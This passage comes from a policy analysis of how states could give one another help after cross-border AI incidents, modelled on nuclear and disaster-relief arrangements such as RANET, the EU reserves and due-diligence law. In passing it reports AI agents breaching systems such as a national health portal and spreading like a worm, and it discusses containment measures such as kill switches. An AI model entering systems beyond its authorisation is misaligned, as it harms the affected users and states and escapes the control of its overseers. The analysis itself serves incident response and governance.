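However, the norm covers only "malicious" acts. Apparently nobody intended harm in OpenAI's breach of Australia's Medicare portal, so an official who wanted to avoid a request for help could have replied that the norm did not apply. Australia could have claimed the service as critical, since each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical, but that would not have made the breach malicious. A rule for AI incidents would have to drop the word "malicious" and apply according to an incident's effects.

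### A distress call for cyberspace

The UN experts included a version of law professor Duncan Hollis's duty to assist among the 2015 norms, according to his Temple Law School profile, *Duncan Hollis*. Hollis (2011), in *An e-SOS for Cyberspace*, starts from the law of the sea, under which anyone who hears a ship's distress call must give whatever help they reasonably can. Criminal law and the law of war both depend on identifying an attacker, which is hard to do on the internet. Hollis would therefore require states to help victims of the most severe attacks, those that take lives or disrupt critical infrastructure, without asking who is to blame.

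The duty would help only if it fell on someone able to act. At sea, it falls on the nearest ship, which is able to help because it is close. Jensen (2011), in *Eric Jensen responds to Duncan Hollis*, objects that someone in the building next door to a hacked computer is no better placed to help than someone on the other side of the world. Hollis (2011), in *Duncan B. Hollis Responds to Professors Eric Jensen and Jonathan Zittrain*, replies that the duty should depend on "technical proximity". Comcast, an American internet provider, should have to stop a flood of hostile traffic that crosses its network. If the victim traces an attack to a country, that country should have to help, even if it is only the last of several places the attack passed through. First responders could call on others if they could not cope alone.

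Jensen had foreseen part of this answer. During an attack, the victim often does not know what is happening or where it comes from, so it cannot tell who is technically closest. The published version of his reply, *A Response to Duncan Hollis, An e-SOS for Cyberspace* (2011), lists attribution as a continuing problem. Hollis wanted a rule that worked without attribution, but technical proximity still requires some, since the victim must at least trace the path of the attack. For AI, the objection is weaker when a known company runs the model, because the victim may be able to find the product's name on its invoices. It still applies fully when an unidentified agent has broken in.

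Jensen also fears that requests would be so frequent that America's National Security Agency would become the first line of defence for much of the world. Hollis notes that the US Coast Guard received 31,562 distress calls in 2003 and saved an estimated 5,104 lives, so a rescue system can survive heavy use. But American taxpayers fund the Coast Guard mainly to patrol American waters, and they would have less reason to pay for everyone's network defence. A strict severity threshold for requests would better address Jensen's concern. Hollis would let states define severity themselves, by an attack's effects or by its target, such as a hospital.

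Jensen's last worry is that skilled helpers will not want to reveal their methods to the people they help. Hollis replies that secrecy already deters victims, who would have to show their systems to outsiders, and that his scheme would never force a victim to call for help. But even Google negotiated terms for help from the National Security Agency after a serious intrusion known as Aurora. Helpers could declare in advance what they would provide and on what conditions, as members of the nuclear convention do.

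### Help inside the source state

Much of the help after an AI incident can be given where the system runs, whereas help after a flood travels to the victims. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that after an incident a model's provider may need to cut off access, isolate the servers that answer users' requests, return to a version known to be safe, or restrict what agents can do. Luo (2026) writes that cloud companies, which rent out the computers on which models run, can identify customers, preserve records and restrict access in defined cases. An affected state that requests any of these measures is asking another government to make a company act.

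Only some governments have the legal power to intervene when an AI system causes harm. *The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, which lets the authorities require the suspension or recall of an AI system after a serious incident. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it. California's SB 53 gives officials no power to stop a model. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers report incidents to a government agency within 24 hours and that the agency then coordinate containment. Without a domestic power of this kind, a source state that wanted to grant a foreign request could do little more than ask the company to act.

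The nuclear convention offers a limited precedent for help given within the assisting state's own territory. Under Article 2(5), a member can ask another to treat its injured or take in people it has to move, and under Article 3(d) the state receiving them coordinates that help within its territory. An AI arrangement could divide control the same way, so that the affected state controls work on its own networks and the source state controls what happens at the company. The Law Commission's draft would not prevent this, since its commentary extends the articles to activities within assisting states.

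Stopping a model, unlike taking in patients, might hurt people elsewhere. If hospitals in thirty countries rely on it, shutting it down to protect one country could endanger patients in the other twenty-nine. The affected state should therefore first ask for measures limited to itself or the culprit, such as blocking the service within its borders or suspending one account. Saving the logs harms nobody, so members could agree to always do so on request. The Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention of 2001 already has such a rule. One party can ask another to have computer data preserved quickly, the data must then stay available for at least 60 days, and there are few grounds for refusal.

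An affected state can also take some measures on its own. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. Such an order works for a product that a company offers openly in the country, but not against an agent that attacks from outside.

### Three requests

The easiest case is a model that a cooperative foreign company hosts on its own servers, because the affected government can call the company directly. A treaty may still be useful. The company has to know that the caller really is the Australian government, and it may need legal cover before it hands over customers' records. If many governments call at once, someone has to decide which problem to handle first. The source state's authorities can help with all of this, and can check the company's search of its logs, even if they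 never have to order the company to do anything.

Openly published weights are much harder to deal with. Once people have downloaded a model, neither its developer nor the developer's government can switch it off or recall it. They can still ask hosting platforms to stop offering the file, explain how the model works and publish a way to detect it. For other help, the government best placed to act is that of the country where a particular copy is running, so each such country is a source state. If criminals run the copy on rented servers, a cloud company can close the account. If it spreads between ordinary computers, like the worm that University of Toronto researchers demonstrated in June, many of the machines will be in the affected states themselves. Requests would then go to dozens of countries, and Hollis's idea of calling on whoever is next along the path of the attack fits better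 than a rule aimed at the developer's government. Sending skilled people to clean up on the spot, as in traditional disaster relief, also becomes useful again.

A source state may also deny any involvement in the incident. In the spring of 2007, while Estonia and Russia were quarrelling over a Soviet war memorial, attackers flooded the websites of Estonia's government, banks and newspapers with traffic. Estonia asked Russia for investigative help under their legal assistance treaty, but Russia refused, arguing that the treaty did not cover the request. Under Hollis's duty, Russia would have had to block the attack traffic that passed through its networks, whether or not it was responsible for the attack.

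The UN guidance tries to make it easier for a state to help when an attack comes from its territory. Notifying the state of the attack does not imply that it is responsible, and acknowledging the notice does not mean accepting the claim. This is useful for AI incidents because a government may not know what a company's agents have been doing, and it can help without admitting fault. The guidance is no use against a government that launched the attack itself, which will reply that it looked and found nothing. The affected state then has to rely on its own defences and on other countries through which the attack passes. A fixed deadline for replies would at least let it find out quickly that the government will not help.

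### Should the source state have to act?

Under the nuclear rules on requests, a source state could decline to stop a dangerous model as freely as it could decline to send a radiation team. Many international lawyers would say it has less freedom than that. The no-harm rule forbids a state to let activities on its territory cause serious damage in another. Lawyers often trace the rule to the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941. Fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia had damaged farmland in Washington State, and the arbitrators held Canada responsible and set limits on the smelter's operation. The rule requires due diligence, which means that a state does not have to prevent every harm but must take the steps a careful government would. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* traces due diligence to the Island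 of Palmas arbitration of 1928, which linked a state's control of its territory to reasonable care for the rights of other states.

An article on the law and security website Just Security applies this to AI agents. On its reading, states arguably have to try to prevent or mitigate the harm that agents developed or deployed on their territory cause abroad, through malfunction as well as misuse. Malicious intent would not matter, so the Medicare breach would be covered. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the right to life. Human rights courts have held that states must protect people from natural disasters, so the threat need not come from a human being. The Inter-American Court has also found that states can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad that originates on their territory.

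If these arguments are right, the affected state's request has legal consequences. Due diligence depends on what a government knew, and UN norm 13(c) does not expect a government to monitor everything on its networks. Once it has received a credible request with evidence, it can no longer plead ignorance. Luo suggests that governments could meet the duty through cloud companies, with stricter requirements where harm is more severe or likely and where the company has more knowledge and control. The companies would owe this to their own government, and Luo does not claim that international law binds them directly.

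The main objection is that states disagree on whether the duty applies to computers. Estonia, France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands are among those that regard due diligence in cyberspace as binding. The United Kingdom, Israel and New Zealand say there is not yet enough state practice to show this. The Law Commission added due diligence to its programme only in 2025, and its projects usually take many years. Trail Smelter concerned fumes, and the Commission's 2001 articles are limited to physical harm. A government that wanted to refuse could therefore cite respectable legal opinion.

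A second difficulty is that a government may have no power under domestic law to order a company to stop a model. A state cannot normally use its own law to excuse breaking a treaty, so members would have to pass the necessary legislation when they joined. That is a lot to ask of the United States, where Congress would have to give officials power over the country's most valuable companies for the benefit of foreigners.

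Governments could also abuse the duty to assist. One might demand that a company close a dissident's account, or report a chatbot as dangerous because it insults the president. Treaties on legal assistance in criminal cases guard against such abuse by letting the requested state refuse when the offence is political or when its own essential interests are at stake. An AI arrangement would need the same exceptions, along with a threshold for requests based on harm to life or essential services. An unwilling source state could use any of these exceptions as an excuse, which is an argument for requiring it to explain a refusal in writing.

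States are therefore most likely to accept a narrow duty. On a credible request, the source state would acknowledge receipt, have the logs preserved, reply within a fixed time, and act against a particular account or agent that was still doing harm. It would keep its discretion over anything wider, such as withdrawing a model. Five of the nine countries that signed the Paris Declaration in November (Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands and Norway) already regard due diligence in cyberspace as binding, so they could adopt such a rule among themselves without conceding much. The rule would apply to Mistral AI at once, but to the American signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, only if the companies volunteered or the United States joined.

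## What help would consist of, and who would coordinate it

A government that has agreed to help with an AI incident needs something to lend, people who can use it, and an office that matches its offer with the request. Disaster services prepare all of this in advance. For example, a UN-backed group on search and rescue grades teams after watching them work and re-examines them every five years. A government that asks for a "heavy" team after an earthquake knows it will get enough rescuers, dogs, doctors and cutting equipment to work at two collapsed buildings around the clock. Nobody grades AI investigators this way, and a health ministry with a malfunctioning model would have no list of them to consult.

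### A register of nuclear help

The closest working model for AI is the IAEA's Response and Assistance Network (RANET), because it mostly supplies expertise and small amounts of equipment. Members of the nuclear assistance convention must declare what they could lend, and they can do so by registering with RANET. The agency started the network in 2000 and redesigned it a few years later because problems with the first version had kept countries from taking part. The IAEA (2023) listed 41 members in early 2023, including China, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Gulf Today (2024) reported 43 in March 2024, after the United Arab Emirates registered. That is well under half the number of states in the convention.

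The latest edition of the network's manual (IAEA, 2018) lists eight kinds of help that a country can register to provide, including searching for lost radioactive sources, laboratory analysis, medical support and advice on a damaged nuclear plant. Some teams travel to the emergency, and others work from their own offices and laboratories. Staff who travel need valid passports, current vaccinations and a signed statement that they are willing to go. If local infrastructure has been destroyed, they also bring enough food and water for 72 hours.

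A country that registers takes on no additional duty to help when asked. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, must still approve each deployment. Countries must update their entries at least every two years, but the agency reviews a team only if its government requests it. A team that fails loses its certification until the government corrects the faults. The register is therefore more useful for finding teams than for judging their quality.

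A request goes through these steps:

1. The affected state sends a form through a secure website, or faxes or telephones the agency's emergency centre in Vienna. The centre never closes. It has 29 permanent experts and more than 200 other staff on standby, according to IAEA text in Counter-IED Report's *From Preparedness to Resilience*.
2. A manager checks that the emergency involves radiation and appoints an assistance officer to handle the case.
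3. The officer searches the register. If no country has registered the right skill, the officer can approach countries that have shown it in an exercise or an earlier emergency.
4. If it is unclear what the state needs, the officer can recommend an assessment mission, a small team that examines the situation on the spot and gives immediate advice.
5. The officer alerts suitable countries, which reply with offers. Only these countries, and any others that the affected state has named, see the request.
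6. The affected state, the helpers and the agency sign an action plan that names the team leaders and sets out the tasks, costs, security and confidentiality rules. Nobody has to sign a plan just to give information or advice.
7. The teams do the work. Their leader usually reports within a week, and the agency completes a fuller report within 60 days. Other members of the network can read it in confidence if everyone involved agrees.

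An AI arrangement could adopt nearly all of this. The assessment mission would be especially useful, because a ministry may not know whether the fault lies in the AI model, the software around it or the data its staff entered. The exemption for advice would also save time, since an engineer could join a call within the hour while officials were still drafting a plan.

A small mission can be enough help, as one to Liberia showed in May 2024. Staff at the John F. Kennedy Medical Centre in Monrovia, the country's main hospital, found an unidentified radioactive source in a maintenance room, and Liberia's environmental agency contacted the IAEA. According to the IAEA, it sent two people, a coordinator from its emergency centre and a specialist in discarded radioactive sources, who arrived on 21 May. The source contained caesium-137 and was placed in a shipping container for safekeeping during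 the mission. Left alone, it could have disrupted care for thousands of patients. Liberia had not yet joined the nuclear safety treaties, and afterwards it moved to speed up its accession. An AI arrangement could likewise win members by helping countries that had not yet joined.

The network has also handled larger requests. After Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine asked for equipment to keep its nuclear sites safe. Twelve countries offered radiation detectors, protective clothing, power supplies and computer equipment, and eight deliveries had arrived by early 2023. But Japan did not ask for help under the convention after the Fukushima accident in 2011, so RANET was not used. The agency's review of the accident led it to add a heading to its register for advice on damaged nuclear plants. The designers of an AI register would probably also leave out something important and notice the omission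 only after an incident.

### Practice

The IAEA runs a yearly drill in which governments practise asking for help and offering it. Harvey, an IAEA writer, reports that 39 states and three international organisations spent three days working through invented emergencies in the 2019 round. The agency holds a much larger exercise, ConvEx-3, every three to five years. The latest, on 24 and 25 June 2025, simulated a severe accident at Romania's Cernavodă nuclear power plant and lasted 36 hours. The IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025) reports that more than 75 countries and 10 international organisations took part. Officials had to deal with cyber threats and a simulated flood of social media posts as well as a release of radioactive material. Expert teams from Bulgaria, Canada, France, Lithuania, Moldova, Sweden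 and the United States measured radiation from the air and on the ground.

Five of those seven countries had also sent teams to an earlier exercise at the same plant, according to the IAEA, so some of the helpers already had practice working together. The agency presented the 2025 exercise as a success, as organisers usually do. The NEA, the OECD's nuclear energy agency, said the participating organisations were still analysing the results for gaps.

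An AI exercise would be far cheaper than a disaster response exercise because it needs no aircraft. Organisers could plant a fault in a test copy of a model, give several countries the logs, and see who found the fault, how long it took and whether the teams agreed. Few governments are ready even for this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries. About 40 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for responding to AI incidents and recovering from them. Fewer than 30 per cent had such arrangements for notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. The assessment relies on public information, so it may miss arrangements that governments have not made public, but only three of the 24 countries were in the lower income groups, so the worldwide share is probably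 smaller.

### Two European reserves

Governments make a firmer commitment under the EU Civil Protection Mechanism than under RANET. They assign particular teams to a shared pool, and the EU certifies the teams and helps pay to prepare them. When the coordination centre in Brussels requests a team, the government must send it unless it has an emergency of its own or another serious reason to refuse. Any country in the world can ask the centre for help.

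The pool was of little use when many members needed help at once. During the forest fires of 2017, Portugal could not get enough firefighting aircraft because its neighbours were fighting fires too. In 2019 the EU therefore created rescEU, an additional reserve of aircraft that later grew to include field hospitals and medical stockpiles. The EU pays for much of it, and the European Commission decides where it goes. An incident involving a widely used AI model could cause a similar shortage by affecting many states at once, so a register of teams that governments might spare would need to be backed by a reserve of staff whose main job is to help other states.

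The EU Cybersecurity Reserve, established under the Cyber Solidarity Act, hires private companies instead of borrowing government teams. ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* explains how it works. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, contracts with security firms before any attack happens. When a serious attack occurs, a member state's cyber crisis authority or emergency team asks for support, and ENISA assesses the request. The firms then help with the response and initial recovery. If there are too few attacks in a year to use up the services, governments can use the remainder for preparation, such as testing their defences. This avoids paying skilled people to wait, a common problem for reserves.

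The EU Cybersecurity Reserve has a small budget. In August 2025 the Commission signed an agreement with ENISA that provides €36 million (European Commission, *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, 2025). Spread over 27 member states and the funding programme's three years, that is less than €450,000 per country per year. Recovering from the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service cost tens of millions of euros. ENISA's description mentions no deployments yet, so it is not yet known how quickly the firms arrive or how well they perform.

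Countries outside the EU can use the EU Cybersecurity Reserve only if they have joined the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's fund for digital technology, and their agreement with the EU covers the Reserve. Kenya or Indonesia could ask the EU for help after a flood, but they could not use the Reserve after a cyberattack.

The Reserve also checks who owns its suppliers. They must show whether they are controlled by governments or citizens of the EU, or of other countries the EU has approved. The check makes sense for firms that will enter government networks. An AI reserve with the same rule might exclude the companies that know most about the models, since most of these are American or Chinese.

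### What there would be to lend

Help with an AI incident could take at least six forms. Governments directly control only some of them.

| Help | Who holds it today | Could another state borrow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic analysis of logs | Developers, cloud companies and users hold the logs; security firms, AI institutes and nonprofits such as METR have analysts | The analysts, yes, often remotely; the logs only with their holder's cooperation |
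| Tests to reproduce a behaviour | Developers, AI institutes and independent evaluators | Yes, if the developer gives access to the same version of the model |
| A patched or withdrawn model | The developer or, for openly published weights, whoever runs the copy | Not as a pooled resource; someone must ask the company |
| Defensive AI tools | Developers, security firms, universities and intelligence agencies | Commercial and open tools, yes; secret ones rarely |
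| Computing capacity | Cloud companies and public supercomputing centres | Yes, if the owner has set some aside |
| Public advice | Regulators, health ministries and cyber emergency teams | Yes, at almost no cost |

Forensic analysis would establish which model and account were involved, what instructions the model received, which tools it used and what it changed. An agent can take thousands of actions in an hour, so analysts need software to sort them, as well as people who know how agents behave. Albania received similar help after a conventional cyberattack, which the United States blamed on Iran, disrupted its government services in 2022. It brought in Microsoft's incident team, and the FBI also helped investigate. Chatham House lists forensics and attribution among the capabilities that governments and companies still have to build for AI incidents.

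Reproducing the fault can take many trials because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a hospital's software recommends a dangerous dose once in every 500 answers on average. The chance of missing the fault in *n* independent trials is (499/500)^*n*, so testers would need about 1,500 trials to bring that chance below 5 per cent. They would also need the same model version, settings, documents and connected tools as the hospital, or they might be testing a different system. After a repair, another 1,500 trials without an error would give similar confidence that the fault was now rarer than one in 500.

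Qiao and colleagues point out that two teams can also reach different conclusions about the same model because they use different tests. Radiation laboratories deal with this by measuring identical samples and comparing their results, and RANET expects its teams to take part in such comparisons where possible. AI institutes have started to do the same by testing models jointly. In an emergency, that experience would help a minister decide whether to trust a foreign team's finding.

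Governments cannot stockpile patched models, so this kind of help depends on the company. Companies sometimes help even when they have no obligation to. After the WannaCry attack in 2017, Microsoft published a patch for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting three years earlier. An AI arrangement could make such help quicker by registering, for each widely used model, an emergency contact at the company and the time it takes to return to an earlier version. Chatham House also wants developers to build in circuit breakers, which block particular dangerous outputs, and "kill switches", which stop the whole system. Before it could safely use a kill switch, the affected state would need a substitute for the system, even if only paper forms and extra nurses.

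Defensive AI tools can find flaws in software and write repairs, and some are already public. The finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US government's defence research agency that ended in August 2025, agreed to publish the systems they had built. The strongest tools are harder to lend because a system that finds a flaw can also help someone exploit it. The owner could instead run the tool on the affected state's software and send back the repairs, but the affected state would then have to show its software to a foreigner.

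Computing capacity would let investigators run thousands of tests or let a hospital switch to a different model if its usual supplier failed. Ukraine received comparable help in 2022, when American cloud companies moved copies of government records to servers abroad, out of reach of Russian missiles. Spare machines are hard to find at short notice, so members would have to agree in advance that public computing centres would interrupt other work in an emergency.

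Advice to the public takes the fewest resources of any kind of help, but governments can easily undermine one another's advice. In March 2011 the United States told its citizens to stay about 80 kilometres from the Fukushima plant, while Japan had evacuated people within 20 kilometres. During the 2025 exercise, the NEA tracked what governments outside the accident country decided and recommended. A coordinating body could do the same for AI incidents. If one country's health ministry told patients to ignore a medical chatbot and a neighbouring country's ministry declared it safe, a shared page listing each government's advice and reasons would at least show whether they were referring to the same version.

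### The company that caused the fault

The developer appears in nearly every row of the table, often as the best helper available, but it may also have caused the incident. It has reasons to play down the fault, blame the customer or repair the model before outsiders can examine it. Excluding the developer would be worse, because nobody else could repair the model on its servers.

The affected state could reduce the conflict by separating repair from inquiry. The company would save a copy of the logs and the faulty version before making the repair. Analysts from an AI institute or a nonprofit would independently reproduce the fault and check that the repair had worked. METR examined OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, but only with the company's permission. A mutual assistance arrangement could give such reviewers a standing invitation. Rival developers have the skills too, but they would profit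 from finding fault and would see a competitor's secrets, so they should be a last resort for the inquiry.

RANET already admits private companies if a government certifies their resources before registering them. The IAEA encourages governments to list the equipment's quantity, specifications and means of transport so that the affected state can judge whether it is suitable. An AI entry might instead list which models a company's analysts have worked on and which developers have paid the company, which would reveal most conflicts of interest.

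### Who could coordinate it

A coordinator for AI would need a duty officer at all hours, an up-to-date register, staff who can tell a serious request from a confused one, and enough trust that governments will show it their failures. Four existing candidates each meet some of these requirements.

The international network of AI institutes has the most relevant knowledge. Ten members launched it in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The institutes have tested models together, and some have agreements with leading developers for access to their models. But the network is a forum for research rather than emergency response, and its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The institutes mostly lack legal powers in an emergency,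 and other agencies may already regard the job as theirs. In Britain, for example, the National Cyber Security Centre leads the technical response to serious cyberattacks.

Wilkinson and colleagues, who want the institutes to have formal crisis mandates, accept this difficulty. They recommend that governments place institute staff close to political decision-makers, settle the competing claims of other agencies and secure long-term funding. These steps would take time but would not require a treaty. An institute could begin with a rota of researchers who usually test models but answer calls in an emergency, as most of the IAEA's standby staff presumably have other regular work.

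Most countries have a national cyber emergency team, and these teams have working habits that the institutes lack. Many answer calls at night, and hundreds of teams in more than 100 countries belong to FIRST, a global association that helps them find and trust one another. They would be the best responders if an AI agent broke into a computer network. They know much less about a model that gives bad medical advice, and nothing in their work prepares them for a chatbot that feeds a user's delusions. They would still be the most practical first contact in most countries, provided they passed such cases on.

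The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies can speak to every government. Chatham House suggests that the office could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents without waiting for a treaty. It also suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. The UN office has no laboratory and no experience of running a technical response, but it could keep the list of national contacts and help a country with no allies in the network find someone willing to assist.

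The OECD would be well suited to keeping records of AI incidents. It monitors press reports of them, and in 2025 it published a common reporting framework that gives governments compatible categories while leaving room for national differences. But China and most developing countries are not members, and the OECD's AI staff do not run emergency operations. Its nuclear agency does have a role in emergencies, so members could give the AI staff one if they wanted to.

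The work could reasonably be divided among several bodies. A cyber team would take the call, an institute would do the analysis, and a small secretariat would keep the register and assign an officer to each case. Qiao and colleagues propose a similar principle, that responsibilities should follow each party's actual control over the system, access to information and ability to respond. But a government in trouble needs one number to call, so these bodies would have to agree beforehand which of them answers it.

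### Allies or everyone

Chatham House recommends starting with rapid-response teams drawn from the institutes of allied countries. The teams would diagnose the threat, advise governments and help contain the damage, as WHO teams do in outbreaks and computer emergency teams do after cyberattacks. The allies already trust one another and share intelligence, and their institutes employ much of the available talent. Members of the EU, the G7, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations or the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) could use their existing agreements. A formal international body might become feasible later.

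The strongest argument for this plan is the need for secrecy. Members would sometimes have to reveal an unrepaired flaw, the theft of a model or a weakness in their own networks, and few would do that in front of a rival. Wilkinson and colleagues also doubt that international institutions have the speed or technical capacity to deal with AI, and they judge that no multilateral body yet looks well suited to managing a global AI crisis.

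Money is another problem for a universal body. The United States and China together owe about 45 per cent of the IAEA's annual budget and have increasingly paid late, according to an opinion piece in nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). In June 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, warned that it would soon be unable to meet its legal obligations unless significant payments arrived. An AI agency would probably depend on the same two countries, which would also be home to most of the companies it had to call.

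Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, points out that the IAEA can inspect and report, but punishment depends on the Security Council and the great powers. After the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, the deal lost much of its force. This is a serious objection to an agency that would police AI development, but a weaker one to an agency that coordinates help, because the state that asks for help wants it to arrive. Wasil thinks a body like the IAEA could usefully make sure that crisis channels work and that developers have emergency plans.

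A register open to all states can also keep working through conflicts that divide a selective group. In March 2022 FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian member teams, in part because of sanctions. A year later Russia and Ukraine were both still on RANET's list, and the IAEA was delivering equipment to Ukraine through it. This was possible because each member offers help case by case, so the network can include enemies without needing them to agree.

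Some AI help can serve many states at once, which weakens the apparent case for keeping scarce experts among allies. A rescue team can search only one site at a time, but an institute that finds the cause of a fault for one hospital has found it for every hospital that uses the same model. If thirty governments each asked for an investigation of the same fault, a coordinator could assign three teams to it and send everyone the answer. Experts would still be scarce for work that differs from place to place, such as removing an intruder from individual networks, and there allies would naturally help one another first.

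Countries without an AI institute would lose most if help were limited to a closed group of states. They may also have nobody able to act on the advice they receive. RANET's rules make each state responsible for arranging how it will request and receive help. That is reasonable for a government with a nuclear programme, but hard for a small country whose clinics have bought a foreign AI product. Such countries would benefit more from a trained contact in the national cyber team and a visit from two specialists, on the Liberian model, than from committee membership.

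The EU Civil Protection Mechanism, in which a limited group of countries supplies the teams and any country can ask for them, suggests a way to combine the two designs. Allied institutes could form the AI teams as Chatham House proposes, with their secrets protected, and accept requests from anyone for logs, tests and advice. China would not have to join the teams, but it would have to name a contact. Without one, a clinic in Nairobi that relies on a Chinese model would get expert help from London or Tokyo in identifying the fault but have no one to ask to repair it.

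## Clearing legal barriers in advance

A team of AI analysts could be ready to help within an hour and still break the law by starting work. The case for mutual assistance assumes that legal barriers delay help and that states can lift them beforehand. Relief operations strongly support both assumptions. The support from AI incidents is thinner, because the long delays of 2026 came mostly from companies that were slow to notice or report what their models had done. Evidence does cross borders slowly through ordinary legal channels, though. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for evidence.

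### What disaster law waives

To facilitate relief, host countries suspend rules that make sense in ordinary times. No embassy can process visas for several hundred rescuers overnight, so many let relief workers in without a visa or on a tourist visa. Sommario points out that this may stop working after the first phase of the response, when the normal rules return and helpers need permission to work. Disaster agreements therefore deal with work permits separately. Some also cover professional qualifications, because a surgeon with a licence from one country may commit an offence by operating in another.

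Customs checks can delay relief cargo, so disaster agreements typically waive duties, accept a shortened declaration and let officers clear goods outside office hours. Some medicines, such as morphine, need separate rules because they are controlled drugs. Many bilateral treaties let medical teams carry them across the border provided, for example, that only qualified staff use them or that the team leader declares them. A convoy may also have to cross a country that has little reason to hurry because it has no emergency of its own. Members of the nuclear assistance convention must "seek to facilitate" such transit on request.

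Under Article 8 of the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, the host state's police may not arrest helpers, and its courts may not try them, for what they do in the course of their duties. Nobody may seize their equipment. A foreign engineer can therefore handle a radioactive source at once, without fear of arrest for lacking a local licence. Liability for any damage the helpers cause is a separate question. The immunity covers only people whom the assisting state has named and the host has accepted. The host need not extend it to its own citizens, and a state can opt out of it when it joins the convention.

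### The Red Cross guidelines and the model act

The Red Cross federation collected nearly all these measures in its *Guidelines for the Domestic Facilitation and Regulation of International Disaster Relief* (2007). A host state that followed them would waive or speed up visas and work permits and let relief goods in free of tax. It would quickly recognise the licences of doctors, engineers and drivers once the sending state or organisation had vouched for them. It would give foreign organisations temporary legal status, without which they may be unable to open a bank account, rent an office or sign a contract.

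The guidelines already cover computing in one paragraph, under which the host should waive or speed up licences for information technology equipment and give helpers priority access to bandwidth for "data transfer". The drafters presumably had satellite links in mind. The paragraph deals with network capacity and would not authorise sending patients' records abroad.

The guidelines recommend these privileges for every assisting state. Aid organisations have to show, preferably before any disaster, that they are willing and able to meet certain duties. A host may extend some of the privileges to private companies, but only for charitable relief. In return, helpers should obey local law, send trained people, coordinate with the authorities and give aid according to need alone. They should not use the operation to make money, promote a political or religious view, or gather sensitive political,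 economic or military information that is irrelevant to the relief. The host can still withhold privileges to protect national security, public order, health or morals.

The *Model Act for the Facilitation and Regulation of International Disaster Relief* (2013) turns these recommendations into a statute that parliaments can adapt. The federation wrote it with the UN's humanitarian office and the Inter-Parliamentary Union. The privileges apply only during a relief period and a recovery period, which open when the host requests help or accepts an offer. Foreign governments, UN bodies and the Red Cross qualify automatically. Others apply with proof of their legal status, experience and liability insurance, and receive a certificate with a suggested term of five years. Foreign staff get a free disaster visa on arrival, initially for three months. Officials from several ministries meet them at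 airports and ports and handle the formalities together.

Under the model act, a ministry publishes lists of countries and institutions whose professionals the host will recognise automatically. It does this soon after the law takes effect, so officials don't have to compare diplomas during a disaster. An AI arrangement could list recognised analysts in the same way. But the act would exclude many of the best helpers, because a business qualifies only if it makes no profit or other commercial gain from its help. A security firm on a paid contract would not qualify, nor would a developer that earned money by repairing its own product. For AI, it would make more sense to admit any helper that the affected state has accepted and that has disclosed who is paying it.

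### Radio licences

The *Tampere Convention* of 1998 is more open to companies, because its definition of a non-governmental organisation includes private and corporate bodies, and a member in need can ask them for help directly. Governments license radio equipment because users share a limited range of frequencies and could interfere with one another.

Under Article 9, governments can reduce or remove legal barriers by revising the rules, exempting particular equipment, clearing it before any disaster, accepting foreign approvals and licences, speeding up their reviews or waiving the rules temporarily. Each member reports these measures to the UN's emergency relief coordinator, who circulates an up-to-date list. A state that asks for help must also say in the request which barriers it has lifted, so helpers can know the legal position before they set out.

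The Tampere Convention requires members to reduce regulatory barriers only "when possible, and in conformity with their national law", so a government that never changes its law could argue that it has complied. Article 9 also leaves export controls in force. *How to become a party or be bound by the Tampere Convention* (2025), a guide from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, therefore overstates the duty when it says that barriers "are waived". An AI arrangement could copy the convention's menu and public list, but for a few essential measures it would need to require states to change their national law before joining.

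### The laws that stand in the way of AI help

Since most help with AI incidents would be remote, visas and customs matter less than the laws in this table.

| What helpers need | Law that may forbid it | What could lift the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Logs with personal data | Privacy and communications law | A treaty clause, with national law to back it |
| Trade secrets | Trade secret law and promises to customers | Usually a contract |
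| Classified material, and clearance to see it | Official secrecy law | A security agreement between governments |
| Entry to a computer system | Computer misuse law | The owner's consent, or national law if nobody can find the owners |
| Models, tools or chips from abroad | Export controls | An exemption in national law, preferably one that several states agree on |
| Evidence that a court will accept | Rules of evidence, and privacy rules on deletion | An agreed procedure, and national law on what to keep |

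Computer misuse law punishes people who enter a system without authority, even if they mean to help. The main treaty on the subject, the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, requires its parties to make this a crime. It had 82 parties by May 2026, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026). In ordinary cases, consent solves the problem. A hospital, for example, can sign an agreement that states which analysts may enter which systems, what they may change and when their access ends. If the hospital rents its systems from a cloud company, that company may have to agree too.

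Responders cannot rely on consent when the affected computers belong to thousands of strangers, as in the German police's clean-up of the Emotet malware. National law then has to authorize someone to act. The US computer misuse statute exempts lawful work by US police and intelligence agencies, but not by foreign ones. The simplest solution is for foreign experts to supply the tool and the affected state's own agency to run it.

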